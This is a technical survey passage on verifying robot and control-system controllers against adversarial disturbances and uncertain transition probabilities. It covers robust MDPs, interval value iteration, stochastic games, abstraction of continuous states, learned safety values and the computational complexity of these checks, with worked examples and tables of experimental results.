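With two disturbances, the opponent can force a failure probability above 0.51 against every controller, so the highest possible breaking point is 2.

The designer should use the controller from the game with one disturbance, the largest number a controller can withstand here. The controller from the game with two would pick a after a disturbance at s₀, because it is designed for a second one. A single disturbance would then cause failure with probability 0.55, so its breaking point would be only 1. With two disturbances, its failure probability is still 0.55, whereas the controller designed for one picks b and fails for certain. Raising the breaking point can therefore make failure much more likely once that point is reached.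 A designer who is unsure about the disturbance budget should compare the failure probabilities for several budgets.

Grover and colleagues solve each step with Condon's quadratic program, treating the values for one fewer disturbance as constants. Their version requires two actions in each state, one disturbance in each of the controller's states and a small chance of stopping at every step. Adding intermediate states converts games with more actions or disturbances to this form. The chance of stopping may have to be tiny, which brings back the numerical difficulty described earlier. But the game with budget copies is an ordinary stochastic game, so two-sided value iteration can replace the quadratic programs. Its bounds show whether the game's value is above or below the failure limit, unless the two are equal.

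For reachability, the designer first finds the states from which the opponent can keep the machine out of G for certain, whatever the controller does. The search starts with all states outside G and repeatedly deletes any state where at least one of the controller's actions might lead out of the set, or where all of the opponent's actions might. The remaining components take the place of Z and R. If no finite number of disturbances is enough, the designer again removes the component with the highest frequency, repeating this until the opponent can no longer succeed.

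The main text of Grover and colleagues' paper reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how many disturbances trained controllers typically withstand or how long the sequence takes to compute on models of realistic size. For a fixed controller, such experiments should need little new software, because each step is an ordinary reachability problem on an MDP that existing model checkers can solve.

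## Opponents that choose the transition probabilities

So far the opponent could disturb individual steps, but every transition probability was an exact number. Engineers rarely know them exactly. Estimating the probabilities from data gives an interval for each, and so does dividing a continuous space into cells. A controller may meet its requirement with the middle value of every interval but fail it with values near the ends.

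A robust MDP replaces each transition distribution with a set of distributions. After the controller picks action a in state s, the opponent picks any distribution from the set P(s, a), and the next state is drawn from that distribution. Researchers call this opponent nature. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) credits the model to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

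Once the controller is fixed, nature is the only player, so we again have an induced MDP. Nature's actions in this MDP are the distributions in P(s, a), and there are usually infinitely many of them. At each step, nature maximises the expected failure probability of the next state, which is linear in the distribution. So if linear constraints define P(s, a), one of its finitely many corners is always a best choice.

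### Intervals and independence

In an interval MDP, P(s, a) contains every distribution p that satisfies

l(s, a, s′) ≤ p(s′) ≤ u(s, a, s′) for every state s′,

where l and u are given lower and upper bounds. The probabilities p(s′) must also add up to 1.

Suppose there are no gusts, but we are unsure how well the robot's own moves work. It drifts from c to e with a probability d between 0.1 and 0.3, and otherwise reaches G. At e it slips over the drop with a probability b between 0 and 0.1, and otherwise returns to c. Let f and h again be the probabilities of falling from c and from e. Then f = dh and h = b + (1 − b)f, so

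f = db / (1 − d(1 − b)).

The fall probability increases with both d and b, so nature chooses d = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The worst fall probability is therefore 0.03/0.73, or about 4.1 per cent. At the midpoints, d = 0.2 and b = 0.05, it is 0.01/0.81, or about 1.2 per cent. The robot still easily meets its requirement, but if the limit were 2 per cent, a check using the midpoints would have wrongly passed it.

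This calculation lets nature choose d and b independently. In general, a model is (s, a)-rectangular if nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for any other. Under a weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, nature's choices for different actions in the same state may restrict each other, but its choices for different states may not. The difference does not matter for a deterministic memoryless controller, because it uses only one action in each state.

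We must also decide whether nature may choose a different distribution each time the robot returns to a state. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, this makes no difference for requirements without a deadline, because nature has an optimal choice that depends only on the current state and action. With a deadline, the worst distribution can depend on the number of steps left, so nature can do more harm if it may change its choice.

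Intervals that include 0 or 1 need care. Suppose that at each step a machine stays where it is with a probability between 0.9 and 1, and otherwise reaches its goal. It is certain to reach the goal eventually if that probability is below 1, but never does if it is exactly 1. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) excludes such cases by requiring a positive lower bound for every transition that can occur. This requirement would also rule out the robot's interval from 0 to 0.1, although that interval causes no trouble here because nature makes the slip as likely as possible.

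### Worst successors first

Robust value iteration works like ordinary value iteration, except that each update also has to find nature's best distribution. For the probability of failure under the controller's action a, the update is

xₙ₊₁(s) = max Σ p(s′) · xₙ(s′), where the maximum is over all p in P(s, a).

With intervals, a simple greedy procedure solves this inner problem:

1. Sort the possible next states by their current estimates, with the highest failure probability first.
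2. Give every next state its lower bound.
3. Go down the list, raising each probability as far as its upper bound allows, until the total is 1.

For example, suppose a move leads to B with probability between 0 and 0.1, to e with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and to G with probability between 0.65 and 0.8. The current estimates for B, e and G are 1, 0.14 and 0. The lower bounds add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to distribute. B gets 0.1 and e gets the remaining 0.15, so the probabilities of B, e and G are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.65. The new estimate is 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.135. The probability of e stays below its upper bound because G's probability must be at least 0.65.

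Zhong and Ye give a formula for the same distribution. With the successors ordered from worst to best, the first k receive a total probability equal to the smaller of the sum of their upper bounds and 1 minus the sum of the other successors' lower bounds. The formula depends only on the order of the estimates, not their sizes, so sorting the states once per round is enough for the whole model.

For the uncertain robot, the estimates at c and e start at (0, 0), then become (0, 0.1), (0.03, 0.1), (0.03, 0.127) and (0.0381, 0.127). They approach (0.0411, 0.1370). For a reachability requirement, nature minimises the probability of reaching G, so the list starts with the states where that probability is lowest.

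### Attacks on a Markov chain

*Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2022) studies an attacker who changes the transition probabilities under a fixed controller. With the controller fixed, the system is a Markov chain, and the attacker can change each probability by at most ε at selected states or transitions. Some attackers can change only existing transitions, while others can also add new ones. In a warehouse, for example, the first kind could put other robots in the way more often, and the second could also remove a barrel blocking an open stairwell.

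In a random 5 × 5 grid, an attacker with ε = 0.3 controlled five of the 25 states and could add transitions. The probability of reaching the goal within 200 steps fell from above 95 per cent to almost zero. Transitions missing from the model can therefore matter as much as errors in the ones it includes.

Oakley and colleagues proved that checking robustness against these attackers reduces to checking a Markov chain with interval probabilities. To find the worst attack, however, they used a general numerical optimiser that improves the attack step by step. In one version the optimiser called the model checker PRISM at every step. In the other, a program first derived a formula for the success probability, with the vulnerable transitions as variables. The running times on random grids, in seconds, were as follows:

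| States | Vulnerable transitions | Model checker at every step | Formula first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 10 | 2.4 | 125 |
| 100 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 24 | 720 |
| 100 | 20 | 68 | timed out |
| 225 | 20 | 290 | timed out |

Deriving the formula is worthwhile only for a handful of transitions. In both versions, the success probability is generally not a convex function of the changes, so the optimiser can stop at a local optimum that is not the worst attack. It therefore cannot prove that a controller is robust. For requirements without a deadline, robust value iteration can prove this, because the attacker's limits on different states are independent.

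### Probabilities that move together

Assuming that uncertain probabilities vary independently can be too pessimistic when they have a common cause. Suppose the weight of the robot's load determines both of its uncertain probabilities, and a heavier load makes it drift more but grip better. Let d = 0.1 + 0.2w and b = 0.1(1 − w), where w runs from 0 for no load to 1 for a full one. The worst fall probability is then about 1.3 per cent, less than a third of the 4.1 per cent for independent intervals, because nature can no longer combine the drift of a full load with the grip of an empty robot.

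The robot is most likely to fall when the load is about w = 0.32. With no load it falls with probability 1.1 per cent, and with a full load it never falls. Checking only these two extremes therefore misses the worst case, and the greedy procedure no longer applies.

Splitting the range gives a safe compromise. If we divide the loads into four equal parts and treat d and b as independent within each, the highest of the four bounds is 1.8 per cent. More parts would bring it closer to 1.3 per cent. But even four parts require four checks for one common cause, 16 for two and about a million for ten.

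In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) give an example with two companies that share a river. If one treats its wastewater and the other doesn't, the water quality rises from normal to high with probability 0.5 + x and then stays high with probability 0.75 − x, where x is between 0 and 0.25. The company that treats its water can guarantee high quality after two steps with probability 0.375. If the two probabilities varied independently, the guarantee would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

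They also analyse how much harder the check becomes in theory. The question is whether the probability of reaching a target stays on the right side of a limit for every policy of the opponent and every permitted set of transition probabilities. The answer depends on how the probabilities may vary:

- If each probability may differ from its nominal value by up to ε, independently of other states and actions, the check takes polynomial time.
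- If the probabilities depend on a fixed number of shared parameters, the problem is in NP ∩ co-NP. This means that both "yes" and "no" have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, but finding them may still be hard.
- If the number of parameters is unlimited, the problem is in a class called ∀ℝ, which covers statements about all real solutions of polynomial equations and inequalities. The known general algorithms for such statements take exponential time.

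These are upper bounds, and Berthon and colleagues leave most lower bounds open, so the problems may be easier than these bounds suggest.

Their main results concern groups of agents that must find a joint strategy while seeing only part of the state. With unlimited memory, no algorithm can always decide whether a good strategy exists, so they limit each agent's memory to a fixed number of settings. This is more powerful than remembering the same number of recent states, because a setting can permanently record that an event has happened. With this limit and deterministic strategies, the problem is in the same class for the first two kinds of uncertainty, one level above NP, and unlimited parameters again make it harder.

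In the river example, a small error in the transition probabilities can also break a guarantee that is only just met. From normal quality, one company acting alone can get high quality at the next step with probability 0.5. An error of 0.05 can reduce this to 0.45, so a guarantee of "at least 0.5" fails. If both companies treat their water, they can still guarantee high quality with probability 0.95.

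### Uncertainty in simultaneous-move games

If the controller is still open to choice and both players move at once, nature becomes a third participant. He and Parker put it on the side of the controller's opponent. Each round of their method updates a state as follows:

1. For every pair of actions, use the greedy procedure to find the distribution that is worst for the controller.
2. Enter the resulting values in a table, with a row for each of the controller's actions and a column for each of the opponent's.
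3. Solve the table as a one-step game with a linear program, which gives both players' best action probabilities and the new value of the state.

This is equivalent to solving an ordinary simultaneous-move game with an extra state after each pair of actions, where nature picks a corner of the interval set, but the program never has to build the extra states. He and Parker also prove that the value stays the same if nature has to fix its probabilities before the players act.

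They state that each player has an optimal memoryless policy, which is too strong for reachability. Ordinary games are the special case in which every interval has zero width, and in one of them, the snowball game, the player trying to get home has no optimal policy. For requirements without a deadline, the method can also stop too early because it computes no upper bounds.

In the experiments, He and Parker took existing models and widened every probability other than 0 and 1 by a small amount in both directions, usually 0.01. They ran their extension of PRISM-games on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory and a limit of two hours. The table gives some of the running times for players with opposed aims:

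| Model | States | Exact probabilities (seconds) | Intervals (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots crossing a grid | 20,450 | 16 | 32 |
| User-centric network | 104,897 | 3,526 | 3,729 |
| Aloha, a shared radio channel | 413,035 | 226 | 292 |
| Aloha, larger version | over 2 million | 4,670 | 4,261 |

With intervals, the computation took at most slightly more than twice as long, and in the last row it took less time because the values converged in fewer rounds. The number of actions affected the time more than the number of states did. In the Aloha models the players rarely have a choice, so most of the tables have a single entry.

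In a model of radio jamming, changing the transition probabilities by at most 0.01 reduced a user's chance of getting enough messages through from 0.84 to 0.80.

Games in which the players have different but not opposed aims took far longer to solve. In these games, nature minimises the players' total payoff, and the program searches for a pair of policies such that neither player can gain by changing policy alone, whatever the probabilities. Such a pair may not exist. For the robots on the grid with 20,450 states, using probability intervals increased the solution time from 9 seconds to 2,896. Verifying a finished controller avoids these difficulties, because once the controller is fixed, nature and the opponent together face an ordinary one-player problem.

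### A linear program for robust MDPs

The linear program for the worst failure probability has one inequality for each of the opponent's moves. With intervals, those moves are the corners of P(s, a), and there can be exponentially many. Duality replaces them with a few extra variables. For each state s, with the controller's action a fixed, we add a number λ and two non-negative numbers μ(s′) and ν(s′) for every successor, and require

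- v(s) ≥ λ + Σ (u(s′) · μ(s′) − l(s′) · ν(s′)),
- λ + μ(s′) − ν(s′) = v(s′) for every successor s′.

At e, for example, we can set λ = v_c and μ(B) = 1 − v_c and leave the other variables at zero. The first constraint becomes v_e ≥ 0.1 + 0.9v_c, where the right-hand side is the value of nature's best choice. Zhong and Ye write that Suilen and Pérez (2026) used duality in this way to evaluate a fixed deterministic policy.

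The problem is harder when the controller can still choose its actions. As at the junction with two doors, the controller maximises while nature minimises, so the usual inequalities don't describe a convex set. Combining a separate program for every deterministic policy would work, but the result would be far too large.

Zhong and Ye found a single linear program of manageable size that gives the exact optimal value and all optimal memoryless policies for discounted rewards, when uncertainty is independent for each state and action and the uncertainty sets are defined by linear constraints. The program follows the steps of robust policy iteration, their name for strategy iteration with nature as the opponent. It contains one copy of the variables for each round, and the actions selected in one copy determine the policy evaluated in the next. Very large weights in the objective make the solver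 settle earlier rounds before later ones.

This works because the number of rounds can be bounded in advance. Let γ be the discount factor, and let T be the smallest whole number with γᵀ < (1 − γ)/2. Until the policy is optimal, every T rounds permanently rule out at least one suboptimal action. With S states and A state-action pairs, there are at most A − S suboptimal actions, so (A − S) · T rounds are enough.

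Zhong and Ye also bound the running time of policy iteration itself. For interval uncertainty with fixed rewards and a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic operations grows at most in proportion to

(A − S + 1) · (S⁴ + AS).

The running-time bound does not depend on the number of digits in the probabilities, which makes the algorithm strongly polynomial. The best earlier bound, for a narrower class of sets, contained S⁶ instead of S⁴. For sets that limit the cost of moving probability from one state to another, the new bound contains S⁷. Turn-based games are a special case of the model, because an opponent's choice among actions is also a choice from a set with finitely many corners. For 1,000 states, S⁴ is already 10¹², so the bound does not guarantee fast answers on large models.

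Safety and reachability requirements have no discount. Discounting has the same effect as ending the run with probability 1 − γ at every step, so late failures hardly count. For the uncertain robot, which finishes quickly, γ = 0.99 changes the computed worst-case fall probability only from 4.1 to 4.0 per cent. For the machine that stays put with probability 0.999, it lowers the computed failure probability from 50 to 4.5 per cent.

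Raising γ reduces the error but makes the linear program much larger. With γ = 0.99999, the discounted figure for this machine is 0.495, but T rises from 528 to about 1.2 million, and the number of copies rises with it. Zhong and Ye show that this growth is hard to avoid. An exact program whose size stayed polynomial when the discount factor was part of the input would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, which researchers have long sought without success.

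## Controllers with continuous states

Every method described so far needs a finite set of states. A robot's position and speed are real numbers, so a single step can lead to infinitely many next states. The state-by-state construction would never terminate, value iteration would have infinitely many estimates to update, and a linear program would have infinitely many variables. With Gaussian noise, each exact next state has probability zero, so the model has to assign probabilities to regions of states instead.

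One response is to divide the state space into cells, which keeps the guarantees but works only for a few state variables. Another is to train a neural network to estimate how safe each state is. This works for many more variables, but the estimates alone are not proof.

### Reaching a target against an opponent

*A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control* (Ding, Kamgarpour et al., 2013) extended value iteration to stochastic hybrid games, in which some state variables are continuous and others, such as a flight mode, are discrete. The controller tries to reach a target set K within N steps without leaving a safe set K′. At each step it picks an action a, the opponent sees a and picks a disturbance d, and chance determines the next state.

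Let Jₙ(x) be the probability of success within n steps from state x. J₀ is 1 in K and 0 elsewhere, and each update computes

- Jₙ₊₁(x) = 1 if x is in K,
- Jₙ₊₁(x) = 0 if x is outside K′,
- Jₙ₊₁(x) = maxₐ min_d ∫ Jₙ(y) τ(dy | x, a, d) otherwise.

Here τ is the probability distribution of the next state y, and the integral replaces the weighted sum over next states. For safety, the controller instead minimises the probability of reaching the unsafe set and the opponent maximises it. Ding and colleagues prove that N updates give the best probability the controller can guarantee, and that both players have optimal deterministic policies. They assume that the transition probabilities vary continuously with a and d, but the probabilities may change abruptly with the current state, for example at a wall.

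To check a finished controller π, we replace a with π(x) and drop the maximum. An example from the paper shows how much this can matter. The controller has to bring a number v within 1/4 of zero in one step. The next value is 2v + a + d + η, where a and d lie between −1 and 1 and the noise η is uniform on the same range. If v starts between 1/4 and 1/2, the best action is a = −2v, which cancels the first term. The opponent then picks d = 1, so the next value is uniform between 0 and 2 and the controller succeeds with probability 1/8.

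Suppose a trained controller picks a = −v instead. Without disturbances, both controllers succeed with probability 1/4, so ordinary tests would rate them equally. But if the opponent picks d = 1, the trained controller's next value lies between v and v + 2, and the controller always misses the target.

Most problems have no such formula, so a program has to approximate J on a grid. Ding and colleagues did this for two aircraft on a possible collision course, described by their relative position and heading. They modelled the wind as random and treated the second aircraft as the opponent because its intentions were unknown. Every 15 seconds, each aircraft could fly straight, turn left or turn right. Using a grid of about 715,000 points (121 × 81 × 73), the program found the positions from which the aircraft had at least a 1 per cent probability of coming within 5 nautical miles of each other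 in the next 2.5 minutes. The paper does not establish whether the grid values converge to the true ones as the grid gets finer, so the 1 per cent is an estimate, not a guaranteed bound.

### Cells with bounded probabilities

The finite model can give a guarantee only if it accounts for the error introduced by treating a whole cell as one state. Suppose our robot's controller tries to keep a constant distance of y metres from the drop. At each step, the opponent can push the robot up to 0.1 m towards the drop, and a random slip moves it between −0.5 and 0.5 m, with all values equally likely. If the opponent pushes it d metres, the robot falls with probability 0.5 + d − y, provided this is between 0 and 1.

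In the cell from y = 0.2 to y = 0.3, the probability of falling ranges from 0.2 (at the far edge without a push) to 0.4 (at the near edge with a full push). The finite model therefore assigns the interval [0.2, 0.4] to the transition from this cell to "fallen". Doing the same for every pair of cells produces an interval MDP, which robust value iteration can solve.

The result is safe but pessimistic. A robot at y = 0.28 falls with probability at most 0.32, but the finite model gives a bound of 0.4. Halving the cell width would lower this bound to 0.35.

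A trained network can output different actions in different parts of a cell, and the bounds have to cover all of them. The tools for step-wise verification can supply the range of actions.

### What makes the finite model a safe substitute

Badings and Abate (2025), in *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, give a precise condition for carrying results back to the real machine. They link each real state to a state of the finite model, here its cell. The starting distributions must match, and linked states must have the same labels, such as "goal" or "unsafe". In addition, for every linked pair:

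- for every action in the finite model,
- the real machine has an action such that,
- for every disturbance of the real machine,
- the finite model has a disturbance that gives a matching distribution of next states.

Two distributions match if we can draw the two next states jointly so that they are linked with probability 1. For cells, this means the finite model gives each cell exactly the probability that the real machine lands in it.

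At y = 0.28 with a push of 0.1, the robot falls with probability 0.32. The opponent in the finite model can choose the same probability because it lies between 0.2 and 0.4. That opponent can copy anything the real one does. It can also choose 0.4, which the real opponent cannot, so the worst case in the finite model is at least as bad as the real one. Badings and Abate prove that every controller for the finite model translates into one for the real machine whose worst-case probability of success is at least as high. This holds for any requirement that depends only on the labels.

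They use the theorem to construct controllers, but it also applies to a trained controller. In that case, the finite model has one action per cell, and the network's output must be a matching action at every real state in the cell.

Their case study is a simulated vehicle with four state variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. It has to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas, and its steering is subject to Gaussian noise. The finite model has 40 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 320,000 cells and 49 actions. The opponent chooses the steering sensitivity and the drag coefficient within given ranges. On a laptop with 24 GB of memory, the results were:

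| Range of both coefficients | Transitions | Building (minutes) | Solving (minutes) | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly known | 205 million | 9 | 5 | 0.996 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 354 million | 16 | 8 | 0.995 |
| 0.7 to 1.0 | not reported | not reported | not reported | no useful bound |

The last row shows that the method can fail suddenly. The analysis is pessimistic partly because the opponent may change the coefficients at every step, although a real vehicle's drag hardly changes from one second to the next. Requiring the coefficients to be fixed but unknown would be more realistic, but it would make the problem partially observable and much harder to solve.

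In each of the first two cases, Badings and Abate also simulated 10,000 runs with both coefficients at 0.85, and all succeeded. This puts the failure rate below 0.05 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, so the guaranteed bounds are pessimistic at 0.85, but the runs did not cover the worst values of the coefficients.

### Error bounds and the number of cells

An exact match is not always possible. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Automata-Based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems*, allow the outputs of the real and the finite model to differ by up to ε, and allow the link between them to break with probability up to δ at each step. To stay on the safe side, they count an output as bad if any output within ε of it is bad, and they treat every broken link as a failure. The update for the failure probability becomes

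vₙ₊₁ = (1 − δ) · (worst-case average of vₙ over the next states) + δ.

Even if the finite model never failed, the bound after H steps would be 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ. With δ = 0.001, the bound is 2 per cent after 20 steps but 70 per cent after 1,200, so long runs need a very small δ.

In their main example, a quadrotor follows a ground vehicle, which is the opponent and can accelerate arbitrarily within limits. They achieved δ = 0 and ε = 0.29 m. To guarantee that the quadrotor stays within 0.7 m of the vehicle, the finite model therefore has to stay within 0.41 m. The guaranteed probability of doing so for one minute, or 1,200 steps, is 99.26 per cent.

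For comparison, Zhong and colleagues applied a published error bound for plain grids to the same task. With the same cell size, the bound on the error in the probability was 35,860, which is useless because a probability can't be off by more than 1. Reducing the bound to about 1 would take cells roughly half a millionth of a metre wide and 2 × 10¹⁹ GB of memory. The controller from the plain grid did equally well in simulations, so the two methods differ in the guarantees they provide.

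In both methods, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 20 intervals per variable, two variables give 400 cells, four give 160,000 and six give 64 million. A walking robot with 36 variables would need 69 billion cells even with two intervals per variable. In 2013, Ding and colleagues put the practical limit for grids at about four continuous variables, the same number as in the 2025 vehicle study.

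The table of transition probabilities grows faster still, because it has an entry for every pair of cells under every combination of actions. For a system with three variables and a million cells, Zhong and colleagues calculated that the full table would take 4.65 billion GB. They reduced it to 19 MB by using a single variable that tracks the system's output to within ε. This reduction is possible only for some equations of motion. The vehicle study did not need a full table because each cell had only about 640 possible transitions on average.

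### A safety value without probabilities

The training approach usually starts from a game without chance. The machine moves from state x to f(x, u, d), where u is the controller's action and d is a disturbance from a bounded set. A margin function g(x) measures how far the machine is from failure and is negative once it has failed. The safety value V(x) is the smallest margin over the whole run when the controller plays as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. It satisfies the Isaacs equation, which Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write as

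V(x) = min { g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }.

The outer minimum is needed because the smallest margin is either the present one or the smallest from the next state onwards. If V(x) is at least 0, the controller can avoid failure forever; otherwise, the opponent can force a failure.

To evaluate a finished controller, we set u = π(x) and drop the maximum, as *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) does. One of the paper's test systems is an object moving along a line. The controller can accelerate it by up to 1 in either direction, and the disturbance by up to 0.5. Suppose the object is 1.5 units from the edge of the safe region and moves towards it at speed 1. Under the worst disturbance, full braking slows the object at a rate of 0.5, so it stops after 1 unit and V = 0.5. A controller that brakes with only three quarters of its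 force slows the object at a rate of 0.25. The object needs 2 units to stop and overshoots the edge by 0.5, so this controller's value is −0.5. Without disturbances, both controllers would stop in time.

A controller can have a negative safety value V and still meet a requirement that allows some probability of failure. For example, when the robot with the random slip is 0.55 m from the drop, even the worst push makes it fall at the next step with probability only 0.05. If the opponent also controls the slip, it can make the robot fall for certain, so V is negative.

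A guarantee against bounded disturbances is weaker when the real noise is unbounded. Suppose V is at least 0 for all disturbances up to three standard deviations of Gaussian noise. The noise exceeds this limit at 0.27 per cent of steps. In runs of 100 steps, 24 per cent therefore exceed it at least once, and the guarantee covers only the other 76 per cent. A limit of five standard deviations would cover almost every run, but it would let the opponent use extreme disturbances at every step.

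### Training against a disturbance network

Solving the Isaacs equation on a grid leads to the same growth in the number of cells. Instead of using a grid, Oh and colleagues train three networks together. One estimates Q(x, u, d), the smallest margin if the controller picks u now in state x and the disturbance is d. The controller network learns actions that raise Q, while the disturbance network sees those actions and learns disturbances that lower it. Training needs only a simulator, not the equations of motion.

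They use the result in a safety filter, which lets another controller pursue its task and overrides it when necessary. A switching filter accepts the task controller's action as long as the worst next state has V ≥ 0, and otherwise uses the safest action available. Their new barrier filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

min_d Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x)),

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. With β(r) = 0.9r, for example, the guaranteed margin may shrink by at most a tenth per step, so the filter starts to correct the machine well before the last moment. If V and Q were exact, there would be a permitted action in every state with V ≥ 0, and the next state would again have V ≥ 0.

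For a pendulum with two state variables, the learned safe region nearly matched the exact one computed on a grid. In a harder test, an opponent could push a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables anywhere on its torso with up to 50 newtons of force. The robot stayed safe in 16 per cent of 50 trials without a filter, in 38 per cent with the switching filter and in all of them with the barrier filter. Oh and colleagues explain that the switching filter waits until the last moment to intervene, when small errors in the learned value matter most.

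The barrier filter did not fail in any of 50 trials, but this shows only that its failure probability is below 9 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. The bound applies just to the disturbance network used in the test.

### Disturbances in a learned world model

For tasks with no usable simulator, Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, train a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a state z and predicts how actions change z. Their opponent can alter the predicted distribution of the next z within a limit. They set this limit from recorded trajectories so that at least 99 per cent of new trajectories from the same source should stay within it at every step. A second limit keeps the opponent from producing states unlike any in the training data.

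Their version of the Isaacs equation averages V over the altered distribution, so it accounts for both chance and an opponent. But the average margin does not give the probability of failure. If an action leads to a margin of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, the average margin is 0.8, even though the robot fails 10% of the time.

They tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid gives the correct answer. In one version, the disturbances shift the car's position:

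| Opponent's limit | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Half the calibrated limit | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated limit | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Twice the calibrated limit | 0.7% | 73.3% |

With the calibrated limit, 2.1 per cent of test runs failed, compared with 21.8 per cent for a filter trained without an opponent. On a real robot arm that served a fried egg from a spatula, failures fell from 44 to 13 per cent. These improvements are large, but the table also shows how much the results depend on the opponent's limit. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that their calibration may no longer hold once the opponent steers the predictions away from the recorded data.

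### Why a learned value is not a proof

The Isaacs equation must hold in every state, but training only reduces the average error on sampled transitions. Li and colleagues prove that their method converges for tables with finitely many states, but the proof does not cover the neural networks they then use in place of the tables.

The disturbance network may also miss the worst disturbance, which makes the learned value too high. Li and colleagues report no safety violations on two control tasks after training, but they tested only with their own disturbance network or with no disturbances. Oh and colleagues prove robustness only against disturbance networks whose weights are close to those of the trained one, and their proof assumes that the trained one is the worst of these.

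Discounting causes another error. To make training stable, both groups replace the right-hand side of the equation with (1 − γ) · g(x) + γ · min { g(x), V(next state) }, where γ is just below 1. Suppose failure is unavoidable in n steps, and the margin is 1 until then and −1 from then on. The discounted value is then 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive if the failure is at least 69 steps away, so even perfect training would classify the state as safe when failure is unavoidable.

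### Checks after training and at run time

Oh and colleagues recommend checking the learned value after training. One option is to simulate many runs from states that the network classifies as safe, and raise the cut-off for "safe" if too many runs fail. Fresh runs with the final cut-off give a statistical bound on the failure rate, but only for the starting states and disturbances that the tester sampled.

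Safety can be proved even if V is inaccurate. It is enough to show that every state with V(x) ≥ 0 has g(x) ≥ 0, and that the controller moves from each of these states to a state with V ≥ 0 whatever the disturbance. A machine that starts in this safe set then never leaves it, so the learned V serves as a certificate, like the bounds from a linear program. Checking the two conditions requires bounds on the networks and the equations of motion over whole regions, which a black-box simulator cannot provide. A machine with 36 state variables could again require too many regions.

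The other option is to check at run time. Before the machine carries out an action, a fast simulator can test whether the fallback controller could still keep it safe afterwards against the learned disturbances. If not, the filter switches to the fallback immediately. This can catch errors in V in the states the machine visits, but each simulated run covers only one sequence of disturbances over a limited time.

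A filter also changes the controller, so any proof has to cover both together. Protecting safety can interfere with reachability. For example, the switching filter often kept the four-legged robot from making real progress.

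## What the checks cost in computing time

The running times in earlier sections depend on the program, the computer and the model. Complexity theory instead describes how fast the time or memory that a problem takes can grow with the length of its input. It sorts yes-or-no questions into classes, four of which matter here:

- P contains the questions that some program can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length.
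- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof.
- PSPACE contains the questions that some program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, and both lie inside PSPACE. Most researchers expect these classes to differ, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an internal model, that solve 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that none of the manuscripts brings us closer to knowing whether P equals NP.

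In the table below, the input is the full list of a finite model's states, moves and transition probabilities. The rows about disturbances give the results of Grover and colleagues.

| Question | Controller fixed | Controller still to be chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Is the worst failure probability above a limit? | P | NP and coNP since 1992, P since November 2026 |
| Is the expected breaking point at least t? | P | as hard as two-player shortest path problems |
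| Is the worst-case breaking point at least k? | polynomial in the model's size and k; PSPACE if k is in binary | the same, but with an NP oracle at each step; PSPACE if k is in binary |
| Is the worst-case frequency at least f? | P | NP |

The first entry for a fixed controller holds because the worst failure probability is the solution of a linear program with one variable per state and one inequality per move, and linear programming is in P. Computing the expected breaking point adds a constraint on the failure probability. If the breaking point is infinite, computing the frequency takes one more linear program for each end component that needs disturbances, and there are at most as many of these components as states.

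### Counting disturbances one at a time

The worst-case breaking point is harder to compute because the method solves one linear program for each disturbance allowed. To check whether a controller withstands fewer than k = 1,000,000 disturbances, the method may have to solve a million programs, although k has only 20 binary digits. The running time is therefore polynomial in k but can be exponential in the number of binary digits in k.

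A small model can have a large breaking point. The patrol robot's model has only two states, yet its breaking point was 357. If each gust knocked the robot over with probability one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the breaking point would be about 357 million, but the model's description would be only a few digits longer.

Memory use grows much more slowly than running time. The program for i disturbances uses only the values for i − 1, so the computer can discard everything older. It stores two values per state, plus a counter. The version by Ummels and Baier puts all the copies into one large program, which has k + 1 variables per state. Grover and colleagues conclude from the low memory use of the step-by-step method that the problem is in PSPACE.

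The argument covers the number of stored values but not the number of digits in each. The patrol robot has probability 0.999ᵏ of still standing after k gusts, and writing this number exactly takes 3k decimal places. If the chance of falling at each gust is one in a billion, it takes 9k places, which is more than three billion at the breaking point. Storing exact values can therefore take exponential memory even if the program keeps only one layer of them.

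Rounding the values solves this for practical purposes. Each layer takes averages and maxima of the values in the layer below. These operations cannot magnify an error, so the rounding errors at most add up. With 15 decimal places, the total error after 357 million layers is less than one millionth. Rounding leaves the answer uncertain only when the failure probability is closer to the limit than the total rounding error, and the PSPACE result needs a further argument for those cases.

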